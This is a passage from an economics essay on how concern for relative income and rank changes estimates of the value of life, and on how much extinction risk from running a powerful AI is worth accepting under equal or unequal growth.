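The lower figure uses a Dutch study from 1985, which found that a family needs about 3.3 percent more income to make up for a 10 percent rise in everyone else's. In the ratio version of utility, that means an α of one third. Frank and Sunstein conclude that a worker who would give up $1,000 alone would give up about $333 more if everyone did the same. But a firm usually offers the same safety to everyone in an occupation, so co-workers take the same pay cut and the worker falls behind only friends, neighbours and relatives. They assume that these people make up half of the comparison group, so they halve the increase to about 17 percent,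 which raises $4 million to $4.7 million.

This calculation stops too early. The extra $333 also hurts less when everyone pays it, so each worker is willing to pay another $111, and so on. The total is $1,500, or 50 percent more than the worker would pay alone. If coworkers make up half the comparison group, the increase is 25 percent, and $4 million becomes $5 million. The abstract of Frank and Sunstein's 2000 working paper recommends an increase, "conservatively, by 25 to 50 percent", which matches these corrected figures.

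The upper figure comes from pay within firms. Frank studied how much of each extra dollar workers brought in went to their own pay. Estate agents kept about 70 cents, car salespeople 24 cents and university research chemists less than 9 cents. Frank and Sunstein explain this by suggesting that the best workers accept less than they are worth because they enjoy being near the top, and the extra money goes to colleagues who put up with being near the bottom. Rank should matter most to people who work closely together, as chemists do.

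To quantify this, Frank and Sunstein assume that estate agents, who see little of each other, don't care about rank at all. The 30 cents that agents don't receive must then have other causes, so they add 30 cents to the chemists' share, which they round to 10 cents, for a total of 40 cents. On this estimate, a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise alone as with a $10,000 raise for the whole department. That implies an α of 0.6, which raises the value of life by 75 percent if half the comparison group are coworkers.

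Pay could be compressed for reasons other than concern for rank. Workers may want insurance against turning out to be less productive than they hoped, or employers may be unable to tell who is productive. Frank and Sunstein reject the first explanation because rival employers could hire the best workers away, and the second because research grants are easy to count. But star chemists may take some of their reward as better laboratories or more freedom, which would make their concern for rank look stronger than it is.

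In Jones's log case, with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, a 17 percent increase raises the value of a life-year from 6 to about 7 years of consumption, which shortens the time the AI should run from 40 years to 30. A 75 percent increase raises the value to 10.5, in which case the AI should never run.

The point about co-workers also weakens the earlier result that ruled out running the AI. With an α of 0.45, a private value of 6 became a social value of 10.9, but this assumed that workers who buy safety fall behind everyone they compare themselves with. If half of those people take the same pay cut, the social value is only 8.5, and the AI should run for about 15 years, with a 14 percent chance of extinction.

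### Objections to the adjustment

The economists Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi replied to Frank and Sunstein in a 2003 paper in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, recommend leaving the government's figures for the value of life unchanged, because they see no reason to believe that relative position matters much to people's decisions.

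Their objection that nobody can identify the comparison group from a statistical model is especially important here because the size of the correction depends on that group. If workers compared themselves only with co-workers, no correction would be needed. If they compared themselves only with outsiders, an α of one third would justify an increase of 50 percent, and an α of 0.6 an increase of 150 percent. The half-and-half split is only an illustration. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how people choose the group with which they compare their incomes. In laboratory experiments, the researchers choose the group for them.

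*Economic Position Does Not Matter*, the working-paper version of the reply, adds that people may compare their safety with others' as well as their income, and that the two effects may offset each other. It also argues that even nearly doubling the value of life would change few conclusions about regulation. Agencies often report a pessimistic and an optimistic value, and Frank and Sunstein's figure is below the optimistic one. Regulators therefore have good reason not to worry much about the adjustment, but in Jones's calculation a rise from 6 to 10 is enough to rule out the AI altogether.

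*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, another response to Frank and Sunstein, argues that the effect of their proposed policies depends on whom people compare themselves with, which characteristics they compare and how strongly they care. Under some assumptions, the policies make people worse off. The response also objects to the result for chemists, which implies that people would give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop their co-workers getting the same raise. Some people might do this, but others would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries, and Frank and Sunstein ignore them.

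The objection about altruism is fair, but people who wish others no harm can still lose when those others get richer. Frank and Sunstein point out that someone can live well without a car in a remote Indian village, while a middle-class person in Los Angeles can hardly get by without one. Similarly, a ten-year-old computer is a handicap only when other people have newer ones. The chemist might be glad that colleagues got a raise and still find it more expensive to keep up with the neighbourhood.

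An average α is still meaningful when people's attitudes to status differ. If a third of people cared only about position and the rest didn't care about it at all, a general boom would still bring about a third less benefit than if each person alone received the same gains. Differences in attitude do make the wage evidence harder to use, because workers choose their jobs. *Hedonic Wage Equilibrium* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2009) sets out the standard theory, in which the people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs. People who care most about keeping up with others probably also take more of these jobs, for the money. The pay in dangerous jobs may therefore be a poor guide to the average person's preferences.

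### If people also compare safety

Frank and Sunstein accept that relative safety may matter, since a risk at work probably seems less objectionable where similar risks are common. They argue only that people compare safety less than income, because safety is harder to see and its value depends more on its absolute level. The size of the adjustment therefore depends on how much more people care about relative income than about relative safety.

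Let β be the degree of positionality of safety, meaning the share of a person's gain from extra safety that comes from being safer than others. Suppose that someone who buys a little more safety alone gains S units of utility and loses C units by giving up a dollar. Their private value of the extra safety is S/C. When everyone buys it together, nobody becomes safer than anyone else, so the gain shrinks to (1 − β)S. Nobody falls behind in consumption, so the cost shrinks to (1 − α)C. Therefore

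social value = private value × (1 − β) / (1 − α)

If people don't compare safety, β is 0 and the social value is the private value divided by 1 − α, as in the earlier calculations. If people compare safety as much as consumption, the two factors cancel and the private value needs no adjustment. If they compare safety more, the private value is higher than the social value.

Being safer than the neighbours doesn't protect anyone from extinction, but β still matters because the 6 in Jones's calculation comes from what workers pay for safety. If they pay some of that to be safer than other people, that part doesn't measure how good it is to be alive, and the calculation should leave it out.

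The table starts from a private value of 6 and gives the social value for several combinations of α and β. The figures in brackets are how many years the AI should run in Jones's log case. For simplicity, workers who buy safety individually are assumed to fall behind everyone they compare themselves with.

| β | α = 0.2 | α = 0.45 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 (25) | 10.9 (0) | 24 (0) |
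| 0.2 | 6 (40) | 8.7 (13) | 19.2 (0) |
| 0.45 | 4.1 (59) | 6 (40) | 13.2 (0) |
| 0.75 | 1.9 (81) | 2.7 (73) | 6 (40) |

A small β makes a large difference near the middle of the table. With an α of 0.45, the AI is worth starting only if β exceeds about 0.08. With an α of 0.75, β would have to exceed 0.58.

Most people who have written about β think it is low. Frank, in *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to ...*, calls the demand for health and safety "among the least positional of all demands". The economist David Friedman, who was arguing against Frank at the time, agrees about health care. In *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply*, he judges by introspection that the value of good care to him doesn't depend on other people. The surveys also put health and safety among the goods that people compare least, but they don't show that β is as low as 0.08. β is probably between 0 and α, so Frank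 and Sunstein are likely right about the direction of the adjustment but may overstate its size.

### What the 2005 wage data tested

Kniesner and Viscusi (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, looked for the effect of status in American wages. They matched workers in a large government survey with the fatal accident rates in their industries and occupations. Economists normally use such data to estimate how wages vary with the risk of dying at work, after accounting for age, education and other characteristics. They then calculate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay associated with higher risk.

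Kniesner and Viscusi added the worker's relative position to this equation, measured by wage rank among all workers in their state or among those of the same sex. The estimated value of life fell by 25 to 33 percent, the opposite of what Frank and Sunstein's argument seems to predict. The same percentage fall would reduce Jones's value of 6 to between 4 and 4.5, and the AI should then run for 55 to 60 years.

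Kniesner (2019) explains in *Behavioral Economics and the Value of a Statistical Life* that if status makes workers accept danger for less extra pay, an equation that omits status should give too low a value of life, and adding rank should raise the estimate. Kniesner also doubts that an extra $1,000 from an unglamorous and risky job gives anyone much status.

An extra $1,000 in pay brings a small gain in status, but the worker also accepts a small risk in return. α depends on the share of the money's benefit that comes from status, so a small gain in status doesn't imply a small α. The job itself doesn't have to be prestigious, since neighbours see the worker's house and not the workplace.

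A more serious problem with the test is that a worker's wage rank depends on their wage. Take two equally skilled electricians in Ohio, one of whom earns $60,000 and the other $62,000 for more dangerous work. The extra $2,000 is pay for danger, but it also moves the second electrician up the state's wage ranking. If the equation includes rank, some of the $2,000 will be attributed to rank, and the pay for danger will look smaller than it is. Two workers in the same state with the same rank have the same wage, so only comparisons between states can show what happens when wages differ and rank doesn't. Unless the researchers broke the link between rank and wages in some other way, the estimate would probably have fallen even if nobody cared about status.

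Even a perfect version of this equation wouldn't test Frank and Sunstein's claim. They "simply assume" that the government's figures are good estimates of what people would pay privately, and argue that people would pay more collectively. The wage data cover only individual choices. With log utility and comparison by ratios, α doesn't change which jobs workers choose, so the equation would give the same value of life whether α were 0 or 0.9.

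A better test would ask people what they would pay alone and what they would pay if everyone paid. Davis and Skott's survey about endangered species came close. Students would give up 27 percent more if everyone paid, which implies an α of about 0.21 if people don't compare their interest in endangered species with other people's. But fairness may have affected their answers, and the students were not valuing human lives.

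The 2005 result therefore doesn't refute Frank and Sunstein, but it does show that the wage method is sensitive to modelling choices. In the same paper, accounting for workers' position in the life cycle raised the estimated value of life by up to 20 percent. Kniesner reports that accounting for planned consumption also raised it by up to 20 percent. Each of these changes is about as large as Frank and Sunstein's lower adjustment. Kniesner nevertheless sees people's comparisons with others in several respects at once, such as income and safety, as one of the two most promising links between behavioural economics and the value of life.

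Some critics doubt that the wage evidence measures the value of life at all. *Risk without reward* (2023) describes extra pay for dangerous work as a myth. *On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models* (2014) found that many of its estimates of the value of life were negative, which would mean that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones. It traced part of the problem to errors in the data on job risks. Kniesner and Leeth argue that the most important step is to allow for unmeasured differences between workers, which narrows the range of estimates considerably. If the critics are right, the private value of 6 is unreliable with or without an adjustment for status.

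### Why relative standing cancels out

Extinction would take away people's standing along with everything else they have. But one person's higher standing is someone else's lower standing. So even if status is a large part of what makes life good, it doesn't follow that a society obsessed with status has more to lose from extinction, or that its lives are worth less because so much of their value is relative.

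Frank and Sunstein make this point about safety rules that cover only some workers. If a rule applies only to dentists' staff and lowers their pay, the staff fall behind their friends and neighbours, who move up by comparison. "Relative position cannot be reduced in the aggregate." The rule will be less popular with dental workers than a rule covering all workers, but its total benefit is the same.

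Suppose the value of a person's life has two parts. One doesn't depend on comparison with others and includes things like health, friendship, enough food and the pleasure of being alive. The other is the satisfaction or disappointment of being ahead of or behind other people. The second part cancels out when everyone's lives are added up, so extinction would destroy only the first. Growth that raises everyone's consumption also adds only to the first. Concern for status therefore makes the gain from a boom worth less to a person than it would be if no one else received it, but it doesn't reduce what people lose by dying together.

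The cancelling is exact only if being ahead pleases people as much as being behind hurts them, which is doubtful. Frank and Sunstein write that some people want to be near the top but many more don't want to be at the bottom. The reactions of the California employees who learned their colleagues' salaries fit this pattern.

In a simple case, one person consumes 1.5 times the average, another consumes half the average, and α is 0.45. If utility depends on the logarithm of relative consumption, the first person gains 0.18 units from comparison and the second loses 0.31, so the average loss is about 0.06. If the first person gains nothing, the average loss is 0.16. Both losses are small compared with the 6 units that a year of life is worth. Greater inequality or a stronger dislike of being at the bottom would make them larger.

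We can also use the private value of 6 to estimate the value of the part of life that doesn't depend on comparison. Suppose, following Growiec and Prettner, that consumption is worth nothing at the level needed to survive, that this level is $1,000 a year and that average consumption is $40,000. With log utility and no comparison, consumption is then worth ln 40, or about 3.7 units, so the other 2.3 must come from other things, such as family. With an α of 0.45, shared consumption is worth only 2.0 units, so 4.0 must come from other things. With an α of 0.75, 5.1 units must come from other things.

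If people would individually give up 6 years of consumption for a year of life, a stronger concern for relative consumption implies that more of the value they place on survival comes from things other than consumption. But if all of life's value came from consumption, as Growiec and Prettner assume, this concern would cancel out of the decision, as it did earlier.

### If ordinary lives are barely worth living

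Frank and Sunstein describe consumers on a "positional treadmill", whose purchases mostly keep them in the same place in the hierarchy. One could conclude that a life spent this way is only slightly better than nothing. Extinction would then destroy little of value, and the case for risking it would be stronger.

If that were true, the best choice in Jones's model would be to run the AI for a very long time. With a value of a life-year of 1 instead of 6, the AI should run for 90 years if α is 0, with a 59 percent chance of extinction, and for 82 years if α is 0.45, with a 56 percent chance. If life were worth nothing at today's consumption, the AI should run for 100 years for any α below 1. Concern for status would hardly affect the decision, because people would lose so little if they went extinct.

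The treadmill, however, shows only that an extra dollar does people little good when everyone gets one, which is compatible with a very good life. Someone with a happy family, a good doctor and plenty to eat may gain almost nothing from a larger car.

The evidence on safety also suggests that concern for status does not lower the value of survival. Kniesner gives the standard formula, in which the value of a statistical life is the utility of being alive divided by the utility of extra money (with a small adjustment for the chance of dying anyway). People whose lives were barely worth living would pay very little to stay alive. Concern for status raises the utility one person gets from extra money, which lowers the measured value of a statistical life. If people still pay a lot for safety, by this formula their lives must be very good.

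But people may pay to avoid death because they fear it, even if they get little satisfaction from living. Happiness surveys can't settle this, since they don't measure the point at which life would be no better than death. The ratings from the dialysis patients mentioned earlier are some evidence. On a scale where 0 was as bad as death, they rated their lives at 0.56. If seriously ill people rate their lives that far above 0, the average life is probably well above it too.

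Low social status may also shorten lives. Frank and Sunstein cite two large studies of British civil servants, in which people in higher grades were healthier and had a lower risk of dying. Growth that raised everyone's income equally would not change anyone's rank, so it would not lengthen lives by this route.

### Other people's survival

The wage data show how much pay workers will give up for their own safety. Because a safer job protects only the worker who takes it, the data can't show how much people value anyone else's survival. Most people presumably care more about their own survival than about a stranger's, so the loss from extinction might seem smaller than Jones assumes.

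In Jones's first model, concern for status doesn't lower the value of survival. Caring about every part of other people's wellbeing multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount, as caring about future generations does, so a completely selfish person reaches the same answer as a planner who cares about everyone.

The answer changes if people care about whether others live but not about how rich they are. This is plausible for many relationships, since a grandmother may care a great deal about her grandchildren's survival and hardly at all about whether they become 55 times richer than she is. Let w be the total value a person places on other people's survival, as a share of the value they place on their own. In the log case, the loss from extinction grows by the factor 1 + w while the gain from growth stays the same, and the best running time becomes

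T = 1/δ − v(1 + w) / (g(1 − α))

With no concern for status (α = 0), the AI should run for 10 years instead of 40 if w is 0.5, and never if w is at least two thirds. An α of 0.4 also means it should never run. If α is 0.2, it should never run if w is at least one third.

Envy doesn't lower the value of survival. Someone who resents a rich neighbour might feel better if the neighbour lost money or moved away, but extinction would kill the envious person too. People who enjoy being at the top need others below them, and Frank and Sunstein note that high-ranked positions can't exist without low-ranked ones.

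## Unequal gains and the losses of those left behind

The calculations so far assume that AI makes everyone richer at the same rate. The gains might instead go mostly to the people who own AI systems or the companies that use them. If people compare themselves with others, unequal growth can leave some of them worse off than before, even if everyone's consumption rises.

### A boom that most people lose from

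Suppose that everyone starts with the same consumption, and that AI makes a fifth of people 50 times richer and the rest twice as rich. Average consumption then rises to 11.6 times its old level:

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6

The figures that follow are new calculations using the log formula from the earlier sections, in which each person's utility changes by log c − α log c̄. With an α of 0.4, the changes are

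majority: log 2 − 0.4 log 11.6 = 0.69 − 0.98 = −0.29

winners: log 50 − 0.4 log 11.6 = 3.91 − 0.98 = 2.93

The majority consume twice as much as before, yet they lose as much utility as if their own consumption had fallen by a quarter while others kept theirs. Average utility still rises by 0.36 because the winners gain so much. It would rise by 1.34 if people did not compare their consumption with that of others. Comparison removes almost three-quarters of the benefit of this boom, but only 40 percent when everyone gets the same share.

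The majority lose if α is above 0.28, so they gain at the low value of 0.2 and lose at 0.45 and 0.75. They lose more if the winners were already rich. If the winning fifth already had half of all consumption, average consumption would rise 26-fold and the majority would lose 0.61.

In the original example, transferring about 5 percent of the winners' consumption to the majority would be enough to leave nobody worse off than before the boom.

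### The average, the median, the next group up and rank

Measuring people against average consumption can imply very large losses from inequality. If the winners became 5,000 times richer instead of 50, the majority would lose 2.07 units of utility, which is as bad as losing 87 percent of their own consumption while everyone else's stayed the same. It's hard to believe that the wealth of distant people could do so much harm to those whose own consumption had doubled.

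People might compare themselves with the median person instead. The median only doubles in this example, however rich the winners become. Or they might compare themselves with those just above them. A model of this could divide the population into fifths, with each fifth comparing itself with the next one up and people in the top fifth comparing themselves with each other.

People might also care about rank, measured here from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Everyone starts tied at 0.5, and the boom moves the majority to 0.4 and the winners to 0.9. The table assumes that going from bottom to top is worth one unit of utility and consumption itself is worth 0.6 log c, so a shared boom is worth the same under every type of comparison.

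| Comparison with | Change for the majority | Change for the winners | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.69 | 3.91 | 1.34 |
| The average | −0.29 | 2.93 | 0.36 |
| The median | 0.42 | 3.63 | 1.06 |
| The next fifth up | 0.42, but −0.87 for the fourth fifth | 2.35 | 0.54 |
| Everyone, by rank | 0.32 | 2.75 | 0.80 |

If people compare themselves with those just above them, the people closest to the winners lose most, and the poorest three-fifths gain. If they care about rank instead, the average change stays at 0.80 however much they care, because one person's rise in rank is another's fall. If the winners were already the richest fifth, nobody's rank would change.

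The evidence doesn't clearly favor any one of these rows. The California employees who learned their colleagues' salaries responded more to their rank than to the dollar gap, while the German research found that people compare themselves mainly with those who are better off.

### How inequality changes what people buy

These calculations leave out any change in what people buy. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) models people who divide their income between visible and other goods and care how their visible spending compares with others'. It puts one weight on the average distance to those who spend more (envy) and another on the average distance to those who spend less. The second weight can be positive or negative, because some people enjoy being ahead and others feel guilty about it. If envy and the pleasure of being ahead are equally strong, people in effect compare themselves with the average.

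In that case his log formula has a simple solution. If the weight is one half, then

visible spending = half of own income + one tenth of average income

Someone who earns $60,000 when the average is also $60,000 spends $36,000 on visible goods and $24,000 on everything else. If gains to the rich then double the average, this person spends $42,000 on visible goods and cuts other spending to $18,000. They would need a $12,000 raise to be as well off as before.

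Hopkins also looks at what happens when only the rich get richer and people envy those above them without feeling guilty about those below. Visible spending then rises at every level of income. Everyone except the very rich is worse off, including some people whose own incomes rose.

Models based on rank give nearly the opposite result. People in them only have to stay ahead of those with lower incomes, so a millionaire's new house doesn't affect anyone poorer. Greater inequality can even reduce wasteful spending on status, because when incomes are more spread out, an extra dollar of display moves a person past fewer others. Hopkins notes in *Inequality, Happiness and Relative Concerns* that inequality can go with greater happiness even in models where higher incomes for others always make a person less happy.

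How people compare themselves with others also determines whether everyone could agree to spend less on display. If people both enjoy being ahead and dislike being behind, everyone can gain from restraint, but if they compare themselves only with those above them, the richest person gains nothing. Hopkins compares the rich in this case to a factory that pollutes a river and harms only the people downstream.

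### Whether spending spreads down the income scale

In *Expenditure Cascades*, Frank, Levine and Dijk (2014) argue that when one group spends more, it raises the standard for the group just below, which then spends more and raises the standard for the next. How far the effect spreads depends on how strongly each group responds. If the Danish elasticity of 0.33 for co-workers applied at every step, a 10 percent rise in the top group's spending would raise spending by 3.3 percent in the second group, 1.1 percent in the third and 0.4 percent in the fourth.

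*Trickle-Down Consumption* (Bertrand and Morse, 2016) used almost three decades of American spending data to test whether rising top incomes lead other households to spend more, comparing states where top incomes grew at different rates. It estimates that non-rich households might have saved up to 3 percent more a year by the mid-2000s if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median since the early 1980s. Where top incomes were higher, these households also spent a larger share of their budgets on visible goods, which suggests they were trying to keep up. Middle-class households exposed to more inequality at the top also reported more financial distress, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Trickle-down consumption* (2013). Earlier work by Frank and colleagues linked spending cascades to bankruptcies, divorces and longer commutes.

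Much of the extra spending may go on housing. *Essays on the Macroeconomics of Housing Markets* (Greimel, 2020) reports joint work with Moritz Drechsel-Grau in which a 10 percent rise in a state's top incomes increased the mortgage debt of its non-rich households by up to 5 percent over the following years, but did not affect other kinds of debt. Their model, in which people compare their houses with those of richer people, reproduces 60 percent of the rise in American mortgage debt relative to income between 1980 and 2007. Comparison accounts for only about half of that effect. The rest comes from richer buyers bidding up house prices, which makes other people borrow more even if they don't care about status.

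Charles and Lundy (2013) found that households in more unequal American cities spent more, but mostly on shelter and food rather than on cars, clothes or jewellery. A simple desire to show off doesn't easily explain this pattern, and high local prices could explain at least the spending on shelter.

Lottery studies avoid this problem. Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2016), in *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?*, found that each extra C$1,000 in a lottery prize raised later bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours by 2.4 percent. Neighbours who went bankrupt after larger prizes had more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles, but no more cash or pension savings. This is the strongest evidence here that other people's wealth can change behaviour in harmful ways, though it concerns close neighbours, not a distant elite.

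The best evidence against cascades comes from the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which favoured high earners. *Do Expenditure Cascades Exist?* (Park, 2024) found that households in the higher tax brackets spent about $900 more a quarter afterwards. Lower-income households in states with many high earners did not increase their spending more than similar households elsewhere. Neither did those closest in income to the high earners, who should have responded most if cascades existed.

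The test may have been too weak to find a cascade. The $900 was about 4 percent of what the high earners spent. With an elasticity of 0.33, lower-income households would have spent at most about $170 more a quarter, and the study could detect only differences in that amount between states. Park limits his conclusion about welfare to modest tax changes. Lower-income households could also have lost wellbeing without changing their spending, since under the log formula used for the majority above, other people's spending makes a person worse off without changing what they buy.

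### When other people's gains are good news

Economists call the hope that Hirschman illustrated with his traffic jam the "tunnel effect". If this hope is strong, the majority in the example might welcome the winners' success, at least for a while.

*When information dominates comparison* (Senik, 2004) used data from 4,685 people in Russia. *Ambition and Jealousy* (Senik, 2005) extended the work to more than a million observations from Europe and the United States. Senik split each person's income into the typical income of people with the same sex, education, experience, occupation and region, and the difference between that and the person's own income. She then estimated how satisfaction responded to each part.

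People in western Europe were less satisfied when their peers earned more, while people in Russia, Hungary, the Baltic countries and the United States were more satisfied. In Russia, the effect on satisfaction was 0.49 for peers' income and 0.19 for a person's own income minus their peers' income. If peers earn more while a person's own income stays the same, that difference falls by as much as peers' income rises, so these estimates imply that the person becomes more satisfied.

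In Poland, higher incomes among peers lowered people's satisfaction between 1987 and 1989, when the economy was socialist and incomes changed little, but raised it after the sudden market reforms of January 1990. Senik's explanation is that people learn more about their own prospects from peers' pay when the future is uncertain. The positive effect was stronger among people under 41 and those with volatile incomes, which fits this explanation.

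Part of the effect may be a measurement problem, because peers' income can be a proxy for a person's own usual income, especially when incomes fluctuate. This problem probably grew in Poland after 1990, but it can't easily explain why peers' income made people less satisfied before then.

The tunnel effect probably offers limited comfort in an AI boom, because Senik studied people in similar jobs. A programmer may take another programmer's raise as a sign that her own pay will rise, but a nurse has less reason to expect to become as rich as a technology investor. Senik suggests that this difference explains why Luttmer found that rich neighbours made Americans less happy, while her own study found that well-paid peers made them happier.

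However, a fairly small hope of joining the winners would offset the majority's loss. Joining them would raise a person's utility by 3.22 units, so believing in a 9 percent chance of it would make up for the loss of 0.29. If the chance turned out not to be real, the loss would return.

### How much extinction risk each group would accept

We can now treat AI as a single gamble that either kills everyone or immediately brings the unequal boom. Without AI, consumption stays where it is. As before, the private value of a life-year is 6, so utility today is 6. The extinction cutoff for a group that gains G units of utility is then G / (6 + G).

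The table gives the highest one-time risk that each group would accept if its members knew in advance which group they would be in. The planner weighs everyone equally and counts the losses from comparison.

| Case | Majority | Winners | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no comparison | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Equal shares, comparison with the average | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unequal shares, no comparison | 10% | 39% | 18% |
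| Unequal shares, comparison with the average | None | 33% | 6% |
| Unequal shares, comparison with the median | 6% | 38% | 15% |

When people compare their consumption with the average, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept falls by about a third if everyone shares the boom equally, and by about two-thirds if the shares are unequal. With unequal shares, the majority would refuse the AI even if it were perfectly safe, while the winners would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. The people who build and fund AI are likely to expect to be among the winners. Someone who put their chance of winning at 50 percent would accept an 18 percent risk of extinction, three times what the planner would accept.

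With γ = 2, the winners can gain at most one unit of utility, because utility has a ceiling. In the ratio form, the majority lose 0.33 and the winners gain 0.95, so average utility falls by 0.08 and the planner would also refuse a perfectly safe AI. If people didn't compare their consumption with others', the planner would accept a risk of 9 percent. The difference form can't be applied to this example, because the majority's consumption of 2 is less than 0.4 times the average and the formula is undefined for a negative gap.

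This reverses the earlier result that, at γ = 2, poorer people would run an AI that the average person rejects. That result assumes that poor people's consumption grows as fast as everyone else's. If most of the growth goes to other people, the poor gain less from the gamble but would still lose as much if the AI killed them.

Even if the figure of 6 is a social value, comparison no longer cancels out of the decision when growth is unequal, because the majority lose by comparison with an average that rises much faster than their own consumption. On this reading, utility today is 3.6 in the log case, and the planner's cutoff for the unequal boom is 9 percent with an α of 0.4, compared with 18 percent without comparison.

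The cutoff therefore depends on how governments distribute the gains. Under the private reading, the 5 percent transfer that protects the majority from any loss would raise the planner's cutoff only from 6 to 9 percent. Sharing the whole boom equally would raise it to 20 percent.

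## How concern for rank changes the taste for risk

In the unequal boom, the winners would accept several times the extinction risk that a planner would, because they gain partly at other people's expense. That calculation held people's dislike of risk fixed, but concern for rank can also change it, so that someone who would refuse a gamble over money alone takes it for the chance to overtake others. Economists developed this theory to explain why people buy lottery tickets and choose risky careers. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether people take the gamble alone or together.

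### Why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets

Many people insure their homes and also play the lottery, although on average both cost more than they pay out. Someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before should buy the insurance and refuse the ticket. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a utility function that could explain why one person does both. Under their function, the value of an extra dollar falls as poor people get richer, rises over a middle range of wealth, and then falls again. A person just below the middle range would insure against becoming poorer and also pay for a small chance of a large win. Friedman and Savage suggested that the middle range might mark the step from a lower social class to a higher one.

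The weakness of this idea is that the middle range, where utility curves upwards, lies at fixed amounts of money. If people gambled because that range ran from, say, $50,000 to $150,000, a 55-fold rise in everyone's consumption would carry almost the whole population past it, and lotteries would lose their customers. Ray and Robson's *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (2012) lists this dependence on absolute wealth among the standard criticisms.

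The economist Arthur Robson removed the problem by making utility depend on rank as well as wealth. Robson (1992), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*, shows that this produces Friedman and Savage's curve naturally. The working-paper version, Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, gives a simple case:

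V(w) = u(w) + λF(w)

Here w is a person's wealth, F(w) is the share of people who have less, and λ is the weight on rank. The curvature of V is

V″(w) = u″(w) + λf′(w)

where f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w. The first term is negative, because extra wealth matters less to richer people. The second is positive wherever the population gets denser with each step up. In a society with one large middle group, this happens only below the most common level of wealth. People there have a crowd just above them and few people just below, so a win takes them past many others and a loss costs them few places.

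### A lottery that only a rank-seeker would take

Suppose that utility is rank plus the logarithm of income, where rank runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A bus driver earns $40,000, which is more than 20 percent of the people in town earn. A coin toss would add $4,000 to this income or take $4,000 away.

| Outcome | Income | Share of people earning less | Change in utility from income | Change in utility from rank |
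|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose | $36,000 | 15% | −0.105 | −0.05 |
| Win | $44,000 | 45% | +0.095 | +0.25 |
| Average | $40,000 | 30% | −0.005 | +0.10 |

If the driver didn't care about rank, they would refuse the bet, since losing $4,000 hurts slightly more than winning it helps. Because they do care, the bet is worth 0.095 units to them, as much as a guaranteed raise of about 10 percent with no change in rank.

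A doctor in the same town earns $100,000, which is more than 90 percent of people there earn. Winning a coin toss for $10,000 would raise that figure to 92 percent, and losing would lower it to 86 percent. The toss would lower the doctor's rank on average, so the doctor would pay for insurance against such a risk.

The driver's expected gain in rank comes entirely from other people. If the town has 1,000 people, a win moves the driver past 250 of them, and each falls by one place. A loss lets 50 people move up one place. On average, the others together lose 0.10 units, the same amount the driver gains, so the town's net loss is the 0.005 units from income risk.

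Robson shows that banning gambles like this would generally raise total utility if the original distribution of wealth was efficient. The alternative is a tax that removes the benefit of moving up in rank, so that gamblers consider only the money. This tax would tend to fall on poorer gamblers and subsidise richer ones. That gives an unexpected defence of state lotteries, whose hidden taxes fall most heavily on the poor.

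Growth doesn't weaken the motive to take risks for rank in this model. If everyone became 55 times richer, the driver would still have the same crowd of people just above them in the income ranking, and would still take a bet on a tenth of their income.

### Gambling for a position that is for sale

Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003; final version 2005) assume in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* that society has a fixed supply of high positions, that people can buy them, and that holding one makes consumption more enjoyable. A member of the best club, for example, has more to spend money on.

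An example with two people and one high position shows why concern for rank leads to gambling. Suppose each person has $50, and the utility of consuming c dollars is √c in the low position and 2√c in the high one. If they simply trade, one pays the other $30 for the high position. The buyer then has the position and $20, the seller has $80, and both have a utility of 8.9. Suppose instead that they toss a coin, and the winner gets the position and $80 while the loser gets $20. The winner's utility is 17.9 and the loser's is 4.5, an average of 11.2. Both prefer the coin toss beforehand, even though neither would gamble over money if their position were fixed.

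In the full model, people keep gambling until incomes reach a certain spread. Societies that start out more equal end up with that same distribution of income, so if a government shares out income more evenly, people may gamble until the inequality returns. If the model is right, the equal sharing of an AI boom, which raised the risk the planner would accept in the earlier calculation, might not last.

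Becker and colleagues find that this gambling is efficient when people buy status, either directly or through goods like gold and diamonds that are nearly fixed in supply and have little other use. When status follows automatically from income rank, people still gamble, but they lower others' status without paying for it. The prestige of having built the most powerful AI resembles this last case, since the developer doesn't buy it from the people who lose standing.

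Society may also gain from founders who take risks for the sake of standing. Becker and colleagues suggest that rich people rarely play lotteries because they have better gambles available, such as starting companies or looking for new medical treatments. Such ventures are more common and pay less than economists would expect if people dislike risk. When a drug company fails, its owners and investors lose money, but when one succeeds, patients benefit too. With a technology that could kill everyone, however, failure would also harm outsiders.

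### Why the gambling doesn't stop

Ray and Robson show why people could keep gambling from one generation to the next, instead of settling who is ahead in one round of lotteries. In their model, families divide their wealth between consumption and investment in their children. Each extra dollar invested brings a smaller return than the last, so poorer families catch up with richer ones. When everyone has nearly the same wealth, a tiny increase in consumption would lift a person past almost the whole population. People therefore gamble, which restores the inequality that investment had removed.

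Eventually every family starts each generation equally rich, invests the same amount and gambles with the rest. People bet only within a middle range of consumption, avoiding outcomes below it and not betting for more than its upper end. This reproduces the mixture of gambling and insurance that Friedman and Savage described. In the extreme case where only rank matters and each step up is worth the same, gambles spread lifetime consumption evenly between zero and twice the average.

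Ray and Robson prove that this gambling is inefficient. If people have diminishing returns to both consumption and status, banning it would make everyone better off, because each person would get the average consumption and a middle rank for certain instead of a gamble with the same averages. Their examples of such gambles are careers in professional basketball, low-level jobs in drug gangs, and restaurants, half of which close within six months. They accept that people may instead enter such careers because they overestimate their chances.

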